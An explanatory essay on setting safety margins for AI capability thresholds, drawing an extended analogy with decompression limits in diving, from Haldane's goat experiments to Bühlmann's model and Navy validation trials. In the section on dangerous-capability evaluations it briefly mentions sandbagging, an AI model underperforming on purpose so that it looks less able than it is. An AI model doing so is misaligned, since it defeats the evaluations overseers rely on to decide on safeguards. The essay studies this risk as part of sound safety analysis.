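# Setting safety margins on AI capability thresholds when the harm model is poorly validated: what decompression limits in diving suggest

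## What a safety limit, a harm model and a margin are

A safety limit is a level of some measured quantity at which people have agreed to stop, turn back or take extra precautions. It is based on a harm model, which links that quantity to the chance that somebody gets hurt. The model may be a set of equations or little more than expert opinion. People rarely trust either the measurement or the model completely, so they act some way short of the level they believe to be dangerous. That distance is the safety margin, which some writers call a buffer.

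Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to set limits of this kind. They describe abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to strengthening their safeguards when an AI model has them. The harm model behind these limits is largely untested. Divers have had a similar problem since 1908, when the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues published a method for bringing people up from depth. Diving limits are still based on a much simplified model of the body, and some divers who follow them still get hurt. But diving, unlike AI, has a long record of people using doubtful limits and counting the injuries.

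### Why a diver gets hurt on the way up

A diver breathes gas at the pressure of the surrounding water, which rises with depth. The higher the pressure, the more nitrogen passes from the lungs into the blood and tissues, where it stays dissolved while the diver stays deep. If the pressure falls faster on the way up than the diver can breathe out the extra nitrogen, the gas can form bubbles, as it does in a newly opened bottle of soda water. The resulting injury is decompression sickness (DCS). It ranges from a deep ache in a joint or an itchy rash to vertigo and, when it affects the spinal cord, paralysis. DCS is rare. *Principles, concepts, and perspectives for the improvement of decompression procedures* (Imbert, Arieli and Balestra, 2026) puts the rate at about one case per 1,000 dives among commercial divers and around one per 10,000 among recreational divers.

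According to the *S2k guideline for diving accidents*, small bubbles in the veins are very common after dives, and the lungs normally filter them out without any symptoms. Bubbles are more dangerous when they bypass the lungs and enter the arteries, for instance through a small opening between the chambers of the heart that some people have. Two divers can therefore make the same dive and only one of them fall ill.

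To prevent this, divers come up slowly, pausing at set depths (decompression stops) if necessary, while the gas leaves through the lungs. A dive table is a chart that shows how long a diver can stay at each depth and still come up without stops, and which stops a longer stay requires. A dive computer is an instrument that measures the water pressure every few seconds and updates these limits and stops during the dive.

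In Blogg, Lang and Møllerløkken's *Proceedings of Validation of Dive Computers Workshop* (2012), Karl Huggins of the Catalina Hyperbaric Chamber gives the example of a diver who has been as deep as 25 metres and, 35 minutes into the dive, has risen to 13 metres. By the table, this diver has 5 minutes left, because a table user must count the whole dive as if it took place at the greatest depth. A computer running the same model would show about 135 minutes. The table's crude rule included a margin that nobody intended, and switching to the better instrument removed it.

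Both devices rely on a calculation rather than a measurement of gas in the body. The calculation divides the diver into notional "compartments", each taking up and releasing gas at its own fixed rate, and caps the excess gas in each. Imbert and his co-authors concede that no compartment corresponds reliably to a real tissue. Risk rises gradually, so the cap reflects a choice about how much risk to accept, not a boundary between safe and dangerous dives. David Doolette and his US Navy colleagues explain in the workshop proceedings that an ascent slow enough to prevent all bubbles would take impractically long, so working schedules accept some chance of DCS to shorten the time in the water.

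### What AI developers test for, and what they promise

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a person through laboratory work on a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Evaluations vary widely in cost and in what they can show. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice from an industry body of AI developers, describes evaluations ranging from question sets that a computer can mark quickly to simulations in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. In an uplift trial, some of the novices have the model's help and others don't, and the experimenters compare their performance.

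A model may score low on a capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it poorly, because it refused to answer, or because it underperformed on purpose (called sandbagging). Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything the model can do, through better prompts, extra tools or further training, so that a low score means low ability.

Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training to create a known biological threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of those policies included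 capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, and California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

Most of these thresholds are described in words, but most evaluations produce numbers, so someone has to decide which number counts as a warning. An alert threshold is a test result that triggers closer assessment or early safeguards. It is set below the capability threshold so that the warning comes before a model reaches that threshold.

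AI developers set limits on capability, although the worry is harm. Aviation regulators cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that AI has no comparable history to estimate from, and accepts capability as "an indirect proxy for risk" that developers can at least test today. That seems a fair defence of the practice, though it means admitting that the step from capability to harm is the weak one.

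What a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold depends on the developer's own policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the higher Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Developers can also change their policies. Anthropic at first committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, but it substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main chapters of the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover industry-wide recommendations,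 a safety roadmap and risk reports.

### Four links, and how each can fail

Diving limits and AI thresholds both rely on a measurement treated as a sign of a quantity that is hard to observe, and on a harm model that links that quantity to a harm.

| Link | Diving | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Depth, time and breathing gas | Score on an evaluation |
| Quantity it stands for | Gas loading: how much inert gas the tissues hold | Capability: what the model can do at full effort |
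| Harm model | Rule linking gas loading to the chance of DCS | Account of how the ability would lead to, say, an attack |
| Harm | DCS | Deaths or damage on a large scale |

Measurement is the most reliable part of a diving safety limit. Dive computers read depth to within about half a metre, and a European standard, CEN's *EN 13319:2000* (2000), sets requirements for depth and time readings. The standard explicitly excludes any decompression advice on the display, so a manual that cites it assures buyers about the readings but not about the decompression limit. AI scores are less reliable, since they can shift with the wording of a question and come out too high if the test questions were in the model's training data.

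Inferring the hidden quantity from the reading introduces a different kind of error. Some dive computers take temperature into account, but they measure the water's temperature, although the diver's body temperature is what matters. In AI, failures of elicitation cause this kind of error. Clumsy prompts, refusals and sandbagging all make a model look less able than it is, so a margin that treats errors as equally likely in both directions will probably be too small.

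The harm model can be wrong even when everything before it is right. *Deadly diving*, a review of decompression in diving mammals that also covers the human evidence, says that bubbles start to form at a "poorly defined and variable threshold" and that it is unclear how dissolved gas leads to bubbles and how bubbles lead to illness. An AI harm model has to account for even more, because the outcome also depends on who wants to do harm, what materials and skills they have, and who might stop them, none of which an evaluation of the AI model includes.

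Even the harm can be miscounted. Doctors diagnose DCS from symptoms that appear soon after a dive, and a sore shoulder may come from gas or from lifting a heavy cylinder. For the worst harms that AI thresholds address, there are no cases to count, so the harm model can't be tested in the most direct way.

### A misread gauge and a misplaced danger level

These failures fall into two groups that call for different margins. Measurement error is the difference between the reading and the true value of the quantity of interest. Model error is the difference between the level at which danger begins and the level the harm model predicts.

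Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer believes danger begins at 80 points on some test and knows that the test can understate a model's ability by up to 5 points. Acting at a score of 75 covers that error. Now suppose that danger really begins at 65. A model with a true ability of 70 is already dangerous, but it scores at most 70, so the developer doesn't act. To cover both the 5-point error in the test and the 15-point error in the harm model, the developer would have to act at 60. Repeating the test and improving the elicitation would reduce the test error but not the harm model's error, whose size nobody knows in practice.

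Huggins put a range of dive computers through the same simulated 40-metre dive in a chamber and read them just before they left the 15-metre level. At the extremes, one computer showed 26 minutes left before any stop became necessary, while another already required 15 minutes of stops. All of them had been at the same pressure, and half a metre of sensor error can't account for the gap. Some of it exists because manufacturers accept different levels of risk. The rest comes from disagreement about where the danger lies, which a more accurate depth gauge would not settle.

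In practice, people often don't separate the two when they set margins. A diver who uses the next deeper row of a table is mostly guarding against a wrong depth. Divers Alert Network's *The Validation of Dive Computer Decompression Safety* describes manufacturers taking the US Navy's tables as the upper end of acceptable risk and adding caution according to their own understanding of DCS. That margin guards against a wrong model. Manufacturers size it by judgement, and many computers let the diver enlarge it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The phrase could cover noisy tests, a mistaken threat model or both, and the right distance is different in each case.

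### What "poorly validated" means

Validating a harm model means comparing its predictions with outcomes that its makers did not use to build it. A model is poorly validated if few such comparisons exist or if they cover only easy cases, though it may well be right.

Blogg and colleagues reported that no manufacturer of commercial dive computers had carried out "any substantial human validation", although by the time of their 2011 workshop divers had used the devices effectively for over 25 years. That record can't replace validation, because most dives stop well short of the limit and so don't test it. *Validation of algorithms used in commercial off-the-shelf dive computers* (Fraedrich, 2018) compared four commercial algorithms with results from US Navy trials. None passed all three tests on its factory settings, though two could pass with different ones. *Dive Risk Factors, Gas Bubble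 Formation, and Decompression Illness* (Cialoni, Pieri and colleagues, 2017) analysed 320 DCS cases, of which only eight had exceeded the model's limit for dissolved gas. This gives some reason for worry, but less than the figure suggests, because most dives stay inside the limit and most injuries would therefore occur there even if the model were a good one.

In AI, biological risk is the clearest example of a poorly validated harm model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common thresholds from expected harm. It reaches a provisional minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological risk, the data are scarcer and a key input is missing: expert estimates of how much AI help improves an attacker's chances at each stage. Without these estimates, a developer who can measure a model's knowledge of biology quite precisely may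 still have little idea what a given score means for safety.

A wide safety margin has drawbacks. Fraedrich points out that longer decompression stops use up breathing gas and, in cold water, chill the diver. A developer that acts too early may hold back a useful model or put scarce effort into safeguards that it did not yet need. Anyone who sets such a limit, or judges someone else's, must therefore decide how far below the supposed danger level one should act when that level is uncertain.

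## How decompression limits were built from few human trials

The danger level in most decompression models goes back to several hundred experiments on goats and a few dozen exposures of two men. Later researchers added human dives, more compartments and better statistics, but none could test more than a small part of the diving their models would govern.

### Eighty-five goats and two divers

By the early 1900s doctors knew that a slow ascent prevented DCS, but not how slow it had to be. The best available rule, which its proposers had calculated, was to lower the pressure at a steady 20 minutes per atmosphere. Boycott, Damant and Haldane rejected this rule in their 1908 paper, *The Prevention of Compressed-Air Illness*.

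Their own calculation started from the circulation. Each time blood passes through a tissue, it delivers a little more nitrogen, so the gap between the nitrogen pressure in the tissue and that in the lungs shrinks by the same fraction in each equal period. The time it takes to halve the gap is the tissue's half-time. If a diver stayed at 50 metres until every tissue was saturated with nitrogen, then came up at the recommended steady rate, a tissue with a half-time of 75 minutes would still hold more than three atmospheres of excess gas at the surface.

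To find out how much excess a body tolerates, the experimenters shut 85 goats in a steel pressure chamber, usually five to eight at a time, then let them out into a yard and watched them. Smaller animals shed gas too fast to be a guide to people. Mice showed no symptoms after an hour at a pressure that invariably killed goats. A goat with "the bends", the limb pain of DCS, holds up the affected leg, which is easy to see. But a goat might walk on a broken leg without any sign of pain, so the experimenters thought they had probably missed a few slight cases.

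The 2:1 rule began with the experience of divers and tunnel workers, who seemed not to fall ill after a sudden return to the surface from an absolute pressure of two atmospheres, however long they had spent there. The goats began to show symptoms slightly above that pressure. After four hours at about 2.4 atmospheres and a two-minute ascent, one goat in 22 had the bends, and at 2.7 atmospheres two in 23 fell ill. Haldane and his colleagues then reasoned that when the pressure halves, the excess gas would fill the same volume if it all came out of solution, whether the pressure fell from two atmospheres to one or from eight to four. They inferred that if the first drop is safe, the second should be too.

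They tested this on goats. Ten went suddenly from about 6.1 atmospheres to 2.6, a drop of 3.5 atmospheres, and showed no symptoms during an hour at the lower pressure. After a drop of the same size from 4.5 atmospheres to one, two of the ten goats died and only two had no symptoms. The ratio between the pressures mattered much more than the difference, at least in this range. According to the paper, "no experimental data exist" for pressures much above six atmospheres.

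The rule led to a new kind of ascent, in which the diver quickly halves the pressure and then comes up more and more slowly, in stages. In matched comparisons with steady ascents of about the same length, 103 of 140 staged decompressions produced no symptoms, against 60 of 130 steady ones. Most of these staged ascents were deliberately too short, because the experimenters needed some illness to compare the methods. They intended only two of the staged schedules in the comparison to be safe. They tried each on 14 goats, and two goats in total had the bends. The evidence that staged ascents were safer than steady ones was therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular staged schedule was safe.

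The experimenters had to make another assumption to apply the goat results to people. Goats seemed to fill up with nitrogen in about three hours. Because goats breathe about two-thirds more per kilogram than people do, the experimenters estimated five hours for a person, which turned a slowest half-time of 45 minutes in goats into 75 minutes in humans. They acknowledged some evidence of even slower tissues in the parts of the body where the bends occur. Wienke, reviewing the later history, gives the five half-times used in the calculations as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 minutes.

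The two human subjects were Damant himself, who was a naval lieutenant, and a gunner named Catto. They made seven runs in the chamber, up to 6.4 atmospheres, and then ten deep dives each off the west coast of Scotland, the deepest to 64 metres. On one dive Catto got caught in a cable at 55 metres and stayed down for nearly 29 minutes instead of about 13. His colleagues spent an hour and a half bringing him up. Apart from itchy forearms in the chamber, neither man had any symptoms.

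Tests on two healthy men could show very little about how much people differ, and the goats had differed a lot. Over the same eight decompressions, two male goats had symptoms three times in their 16 combined exposures, all of them mild. Two other males, similar in every obvious way, had symptoms 11 times, four of them severe. The herd also grew hardier during the work because the most susceptible animals died or dropped out. Even so, *The probability and severity of decompression sickness* (Howle, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method drastically cut both the number and the severity of DCS cases, although some divers who followed the schedules still fell ill.

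### One ratio becomes a table of limits

In 1935 three US Navy researchers revised the single ratio using records of 2,341 dives made over three years. According to divetable.info's *Historical Divetables*, they allowed a ratio of 2.8:1 in the 20-minute compartment, kept 2:1 in the 40- and 75-minute ones, and left the two fastest compartments out of the calculation. From then on each compartment had its own limit, which made the model more flexible but also meant researchers had more numbers to estimate.

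Tables of this type still did badly on deeper and longer dives. *Understanding M-values* (Baker, 2019) describes how Robert Workman, a Navy doctor, reviewed the model and the Navy's earlier research. Workman first noticed that Haldane's 2:1 ratio was based on the total pressure of air. Only nitrogen matters for DCS, and it makes up 79% of air, so a diver saturated at two atmospheres has tissues holding 1.58 atmospheres of nitrogen, and the true ratio was 1.58:1. Workman also found that fast compartments tolerated a greater excess than slow ones, and that every compartment tolerated a lower ratio as depth increased.

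This left no useful ratio, so Workman specified the highest tolerable gas pressure for each compartment at each depth and called it the M-value. He then drew a straight line through each compartment's M-values. *Calculation of Decompression Schedules for Nitrogen-Oxygen and Helium-Oxygen Dives* (Workman, 1965) sets out the theory for both gases.

A straight line is convenient because it gives a limit at every depth, including depths where nobody has dived. In an earlier report, *Calculation of Air Saturation Decompression Tables*, Workman (1957) used the results of 46 long dives to produce a table that ran from 12 hours at 12 metres to three hours at 91 metres. Those dives could cover only a few points in that range, so the rest came from the formula.

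### Bühlmann's limit, worked through for one compartment

Albert Bühlmann, a doctor in Zurich, gave the straight line the form that most dive computers now use. For each compartment, the limit is

M = P_amb / b + a

where P_amb is the surrounding pressure and a and b are constants for that compartment. The constant a shifts the whole line up or down, and b determines how fast the limit rises with depth. To apply it, a computer also needs the gas pressure in the compartment, which follows from Haldane's reasoning about half-times:

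P(t) = P_lung + (P_start − P_lung) × 2^(−t/T)

Here P_lung is the nitrogen pressure in the lungs, P_start is the initial nitrogen pressure in the compartment, t is the time in minutes, and T is the half-time.

Take the compartment with a half-time of 8 minutes, for which a is 1.0 bar and b is 0.6514, and a diver who breathes air at 30 metres. The surrounding pressure is about 1 bar at the surface and 4 bar at depth. When the diver surfaces, the compartment may hold at most 1/0.6514 + 1.0, or 2.54 bar. Water vapour takes up about 0.06 bar in the lungs and nitrogen makes up 79% of the rest, so the nitrogen pressure there is 0.74 bar at the surface and 3.11 bar at 30 metres. The gap is 2.37 bar, and after t minutes the compartment holds

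P(t) = 3.11 − 2.37 × 2^(−t/8)

That comes to 1.93 bar after 8 minutes and 2.52 bar after 16 minutes. The compartment reaches its surfacing limit after about 16 minutes, if we ignore the gas that moves during descent and ascent.

If the diver stays for 25 minutes, the compartment holds 2.84 bar, which is above the limit for surfacing. At 3 metres the limit is 1.3/0.6514 + 1.0, or 3.00 bar, so the diver may go up to 3 metres and wait there. After about two minutes, the pressure in this compartment has dropped to 2.54 bar.

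A real dive computer runs this check on all the compartments at once and uses the most restrictive result. On dives shallower than about 23 metres, the nitrogen pressure in the lungs is below 2.54 bar, so the 8-minute compartment can never reach its surfacing limit. Slower compartments, which have lower limits, determine how long the diver can stay at those depths.

The answer is quite sensitive to the constants. If the true surfacing limit of the 8-minute compartment were 10% lower, the same calculation would give 12 minutes instead of 16. Many dive computers let a diver who distrusts the full limit lower it with gradient factors, but somebody first has to estimate that limit. Bühlmann's ZHL-16C has a half-time and two constants for each of its 16 compartments, or 48 adjustable numbers. Imbert and colleagues say that adjusting these numbers through successive versions took Bühlmann a lifetime.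 They class the model as descriptive, meaning that it interpolates well between the kinds of dive Bühlmann tested, but there is little reason to trust it outside them. Technical divers now use dive computers at 200 metres and beyond.

*Conservative Diving*, from the Divers Alert Network (DAN), compares Bühlmann's experiments to the navies' human trials only "to some extent". More dives would help less than one might expect, because most of the information about where a limit lies comes from cases of decompression sickness, and any ethical programme of trials produces few of them. A dive that ends well mostly confirms that the limit is not much too high.

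### Models that estimate the chance of injury

A limit of Haldane's or Bühlmann's type gives a yes-or-no answer, although, as Howle and colleagues point out, when many divers make exactly the same dive, often only a few of them get DCS. Since the 1980s, researchers have therefore also built probabilistic models. These still track gas in compartments, but turn the excess into a probability:

P(DCS) = 1 − e^(−R)

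R is the accumulated hazard. It grows with the amount of excess gas in each compartment and how long the excess lasts, and each compartment has its own weight. An R of zero means no risk, and an R of 0.04 means a 3.9% risk.

The modellers choose the half-times and weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For example, ten identical dives might produce one case of DCS. If the risk per dive were 2%, the chance of that exact record (this diver ill, those nine well) would be 0.02 × 0.98^9, or 1.7%. At a risk of 30% it would be 1.2%, and at 10% it would be 3.9%, the highest possible, so the estimate is 10%. For thousands of different dives, a computer multiplies the predicted risk of every dive that ended in DCS by the predicted chance of no DCS for every dive that didn't, then adjusts the half-times and weights until the product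 is as large as possible.

Howle and colleagues fitted their model to 3,322 dives made by the American, British and Canadian militaries between 1944 and 1997. These produced 190 cases of DCS and another 110 marginal ones, mostly brief aches that went away by themselves. A major advantage of the method is that it pools data from different schedules. A schedule that five people have dived provides almost no information on its own, but it can help estimate a half-time that also applies to hundreds of other dives. Because the model gives a probability, its users can set a risk target and compute a schedule that meets it. They can also compare two models by how well each fits the same data.

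The data also limit what such a model can estimate. About 5.7% of the dives in that collection ended in DCS, because experimenters had chosen many severe dives. A recreational diver's risk is perhaps hundreds of times lower, and a curve that fits well at 5% may be badly off at 0.01%. Only 20 to 38 of the 190 cases were serious, depending on whether mild tingling and numbness count. The version that Howle and colleagues started from has only three compartments and seven adjustable numbers. Fitting seven numbers to 190 cases seems more realistic than fitting 48.

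The US Navy uses both kinds of model. Its Thalmann algorithm, named after the Navy doctor Edward Thalmann, has compartments and M-values like Workman's. Gas enters a compartment exponentially, but once the compartment holds a large enough excess, gas leaves at a constant rate. This is slower than exponential release, so it requires longer stops. The algorithm is simple enough to run on a dive computer, whereas a full probabilistic model takes far more computing because it has to search for the shortest schedule that stays within a risk target.

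*Validation of XVal-He-8_040 and XVal-He-9_040* (Doolette, Murphy and Gerth, 2019) describes how the Navy Experimental Diving Unit (NEDU) fitted the simpler Thalmann algorithm to the output of a more complicated probabilistic model. An optimisation program chose M-values so that the algorithm would reproduce a large set of the probabilistic model's schedules, each with an estimated DCS risk of 4%. Dive data influenced these M-values only through the probabilistic model, which had been fitted to old dives, and this makes a new trial all the more necessary.

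### How much a clean record proves

The risk may still be considerable even if nobody gets hurt in a trial. If every dive carries the same risk p of injury and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no injuries in n dives is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher risk, a trial without injuries would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the risk.

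Sixty dives without illness therefore put an upper bound of about 5% on the risk, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300. None of the 14 goats that Haldane tested on a schedule he meant to be safe became ill. By the same reasoning, the true risk for a goat could still have been as high as 19%. (The shortcut gives a slightly higher bound because it overstates the risk for small trials.)

DAN holds that recreational diving should keep the risk of decompression sickness below 1%, and says that 100 symptom-free dives on a schedule would not be enough to show that the schedule meets this limit. It says nearly 300 would show it with 90% confidence. This is slightly off, since 300 such dives give 95% confidence and 230 are enough for 90%. Each schedule covers one combination of depth and time, and the US Navy's air tables once had 295 of them. At 300 dives each, showing that the risk is below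 1% on every schedule would take 88,500 dives without a case.

Ordinary use doesn't make up for the lack of trials either. DAN describes a Navy review of 16,170 dives logged between 1971 and 1978. Of the 295 schedules, divers had used only 43 at least 100 times and had never used half. The overall rate of DCS was 1.25%, but among schedules with more than 50 dives it ranged from zero to 4.8%, and longer dives tended to have higher rates. Because risk varied so much across the schedules the model produced, a test of a few could easily have missed the riskiest ones.

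### A naval trial with its rules fixed in advance

Since nobody can test every schedule, a naval trial usually tests a handful and pools the results. Pooling is legitimate if the model predicts about the same risk for each schedule tested. The 2019 NEDU validation is a good example because its report includes the stopping rules, the arithmetic behind them and the outcome of every dive.

The new schedules were for long single dives on a mixture of helium and oxygen. The Navy already had tables for that mixture, with an estimated DCS risk of 2.3%, and 1.5% of dives in manned tests had ended in DCS. But those tables required extremely long ascents after long dives, so NEDU wanted faster ascents at an estimated risk of 4%. Forty-four Navy divers worked in a flooded pressure chamber at the equivalent of 49 to 61 metres for 82 to 150 minutes, walking on treadmills and lifting 40-kilogram kettlebells.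 They then climbed into a dry chamber to finish a decompression that took up to about six hours.

Doolette and colleagues are frank that no practicable number of dives can show with high confidence that a small risk is below some smaller figure. They designed the trial to reject the algorithm if it did badly and otherwise to accept it. The ceiling was 5%, the highest estimated risk that the Navy accepted for normal dives. The trial would end in rejection as soon as the cases showed, with 95% confidence, that the true risk was above the ceiling:

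| Cases of DCS | Reject if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 4 | 28 dives |
| 5 | 40 dives |
| 6 | 53 dives |
| 7 | 67 dives |
| 8 | 81 dives |
| 9 | 95 dives |
| 10 | 110 dives |

Fewer than four cases could not stop the trial, because two or three early ones might be bad luck. The schedule would have been accepted early after 99 dives without a case, since 3/99 puts the upper bound on the risk at 3%. Otherwise, the trial would run to 120 dives. Setting these rules beforehand protected the divers from having to keep testing a plainly bad schedule. It also prevented the experimenters from choosing the acceptable number of cases after seeing the results.

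One diver got DCS, with pain in his right leg that began on the way to the surface after the longest of the 49-metre dives and settled in the knee. Recompression cured him completely. One case in 120 is 0.8%, with 95% confidence limits of 0.02% and 4.6%. The upper limit was just under the ceiling, which met the Navy's requirement for validation.

The report puts the chance of wrongly passing a schedule with a risk above 5% at 3.4%, but that figure assumes that every true risk from 5% to 100% is equally likely. Including the very high risks lowers it, because a trial will easily catch a schedule that injures half its divers. Under the more realistic assumption that the risk can't exceed 24%, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 16.1%. The rules are weakest when the true risk is just above the 5% ceiling. At a true risk of 8%, there is still a 61% chance of fewer than ten cases in 110 dives,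 which is all that the last row of the table requires for a pass.

The result also depended on what counted as a case. Three times, a diver had itching or skin discomfort during decompression that went away before surfacing, and under the definition NEDU had adopted, these incidents were not DCS. A broader definition would have given four cases in 120 dives. Four cases would not have triggered any of the rejection rules, but the upper confidence limit would have been 8.3%, well over the ceiling.

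Some of the 44 divers made a single dive and one made 11, yet the analysis treats all 120 dives as independent. The justification is that in earlier Navy trials, including one on deep stops, the same diver had repeated the same dive and fallen ill only some of the time. Chance clearly matters, then, but this doesn't show that all divers are equally susceptible, and Haldane's experiments on goats suggest they aren't. The subjects were all men, averaging about 34 years old, and they decompressed warm and dry, which may have lowered their risk. The algorithm can compute schedules down to 91 metres, but the trial stopped at 61, and the report states that nobody has validated the new M-values on people outside the tested range.

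Despite these limitations, the trial was a genuine validation because the model could have failed. Most recreational products have never been tested this way. DAN calls a model "primary" if its makers tried it on people, and "secondary" if they adjusted it until its times resembled those of a primary model. Such adjustment is easy enough for a "square" dive, in which the diver goes down, stays at one depth and comes up. It is far less reliable for several dives a day at changing depths, where two models that agree on square dives may differ.

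Better computing doesn't remove the problem. In *A gradient-based optimization model for predicting decompression sickness risk*, Schirato, Pieri and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to train a risk model on 924 dive profiles from the NEDU tables, each labelled with a risk of either 2.3% or 4%. They equate this data to the analysis of about 35,000 real dives, but the labels are calculated risks, not outcomes of actual dives. The model's predictions differ from the labels by 0.535 percentage points on average, whereas answering 3.15% every time would give an average error of 0.85 points. The 0.535 figure measures agreement with the Navy's calculation, so any mistake in that calculation would carry over to the model.

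Schirato and colleagues also tested the model on 31 real dives to about 90 metres. It predicted an average risk of 4.9%, or one or two cases, and there were three. This result is compatible with a good model and with one that understates the risk several times over. All three injured divers had dived in the previous day or two, which the model does not account for.

### Bubbles as a stand-in for illness

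Researchers can make up for the shortage of DCS cases by counting bubbles, which are far more common than illness and visible on ultrasound as they pass through the heart. The Canadian military did this in its trials and designed its tables to keep bubble grades low, on the reasoning that DCS would then be rare too. DAN reports that a grade of 2 or below is associated with a very safe dive, but concedes that the link between bubbles and symptoms is "not straightforward".

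The NEDU trial shows how weak the link between bubbles and DCS can be. The researchers scanned each diver's heart four times in the two hours after surfacing, first at rest and then after the diver had bent an arm and a leg, which shakes bubbles loose. Grade 0 meant no visible bubbles, grade 2 at least one every four heartbeats, and grade 5 a "white-out" in which individual bubbles were indistinguishable. The typical peak grade was 0 at rest and 3 after movement, when some divers reached 5. None of the 119 dives with scans ended in DCS. The one diver who got sick was back under pressure 18 minutes after surfacing, so he was never scanned.

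Many bubbles are weak evidence that a particular diver will fall ill. Detecting few is better evidence of safety, but scans can miss bubbles. Imbert and colleagues put the smallest bubble that ordinary Doppler ultrasound can detect at 10 to 30 microns across, whereas bubbles are about 1 micron across when they detach from a blood vessel wall. The NEDU scans were of blood returning to the heart, and a bubble that hurts a knee or damages the spinal cord may never pass that way. Haldane and his colleagues blamed bubbles for most of the severe symptoms they saw, but judged their schedules by the goats' symptoms.

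Ultrasound is most useful for comparing schedules, since every dive yields a bubble grade and researchers need not wait for an injury. Even so, Doolette and colleagues found no difference in grades between their five planned schedules, and warned that 16 to 28 dives on each may well have been too few to reveal one. To turn a difference in grades into a difference in risk, they would also need to know how often each grade leads to DCS, which they could learn only from dives on which people fall ill.

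## Deciding which harm to prevent and how much risk to accept

The NEDU trial tested its new schedules against a risk ceiling of 5%. If the Navy had chosen 2%, the same result of one sore knee in 120 dives would not have been enough to accept them. Nobody can measure a safety margin until someone decides which injury counts and how often it may happen, because a diver may have a wide margin against paralysis and none against joint pain.

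### The rates that navies accept

The US Navy has separate limits for mild and serious DCS. Howle and colleagues trace them to discussions at the Naval Sea Systems Command, reported in 2000. Officials there agreed that more than two mild cases per 100 routine dives would hurt morale and slow operations. They would accept at most one serious case, affecting the nerves, heart or lungs, per 1,000 dives. Howle and colleagues also quote US commercial diving operators and two researchers, Shields and Lee, who thought no rate of serious DCS was acceptable at work.

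| Who | Mild DCS | Serious DCS |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 2% | 0.1% |
| US commercial operators | 0.02–0.1% | 0–0.025% |
| Shields and Lee | Under 0.5% for all DCS | None |

The Navy accepts a 2% risk of mild DCS and a 0.1% risk of serious DCS, a ratio of 20 to 1. Among the 190 cases that Howle and colleagues analysed, the ratio of mild to serious cases was only 4 to 1 if tingling and numbness count as serious, and 8.5 to 1 if they don't. A dive with a 0.1% risk of serious DCS should therefore have a mild risk of roughly 0.4% or 0.85%, well below the 2% limit. In practice, then, the limit on serious DCS, rather than the limit on mild DCS, determines how long a diver can stay down.

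Their model supported this. It matched the Navy's existing no-stop limits reasonably well only when tingling counted as mild and the tolerated risk of serious DCS was 0.2%, twice the official figure. Either the Navy was accepting more serious DCS than it had said, or the model overestimated the risk. It is hard to tell which from only 20 serious cases.

Thalmann (2003), in *Suitability of the USN MK 15 (VVAL18) Decompression Algorithm for Air Diving*, describes an earlier attempt to agree on acceptable risks for tables that Navy researchers proposed in 1993. Diving supervisors and representatives of the fleet and special forces agreed on a target risk of 2.3% for dives with up to 20 minutes of decompression. This was about the risk of the no-stop dives that the Navy already allowed at medium depths, and such dives often took place far from a recompression chamber. The target rose to 5% for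 an hour of decompression, on the assumption that a chamber was within reasonable distance. It rose to 10% for the longest decompressions, but only with a chamber and medical staff at the dive site.

Thalmann points out that a single percentage doesn't show how severe the cases are, so he sorted the 120 DCS cases from 2,251 trial dives by severity. About 77% were joint pain or rashes, 12% involved tingling, and 11% involved weakness or worse. None of the last group occurred on dives with a predicted risk below 6.5%, which supports a 5% limit. But only about half the dives, some 1,100, were below 6.5%. Even with no serious cases in that many dives, the true risk of one could still be almost 0.3%, three times what the Navy later said it would accept.

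Fleet operators found the 1993 tables too cautious anyway. They objected to the shorter no-stop limits and longer decompression stops, and the Navy held the tables back.

A target of 5% can be consistent with a tolerance of 2%, because the target applies to a particular schedule dived to its limit, while the tolerance can apply to all routine dives together, most of which stop well short. Norwegian Diving and Treatment Tables puts the rate of treated DCS at 0.05–0.2% per dive or per hour, and notes that this seems to conflict with the predicted probabilities. Risk also accumulates over repeated dives. Thalmann found that two deep dives in a day, each planned to a 5% target, could carry a combined risk of more than 8%.

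### What NASA accepts before a spacewalk

A spacesuit holds less than a third of sea-level pressure, so an astronaut who puts one on can get decompression sickness, as a diver can when surfacing. Astronauts breathe oxygen beforehand to wash out nitrogen, a procedure called prebreathing. NASA's *Decompression Sickness (DCS) Risk Mitigation* gives the agency's limits: mild DCS in at most 15% of exposures, the highest grade of bubbles in at most 20%, and no serious DCS. Each programme must meet these limits with 95% confidence.

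NASA's 15% tolerance is more than seven times the US Navy's and at least 150 times the commercial operators'. The disease is the same, so physiology can't explain the gap. NASA requires spacecraft to be able to treat DCS, and repressurization often clears mild symptoms. Long prebreathing takes hours of an astronaut's day.

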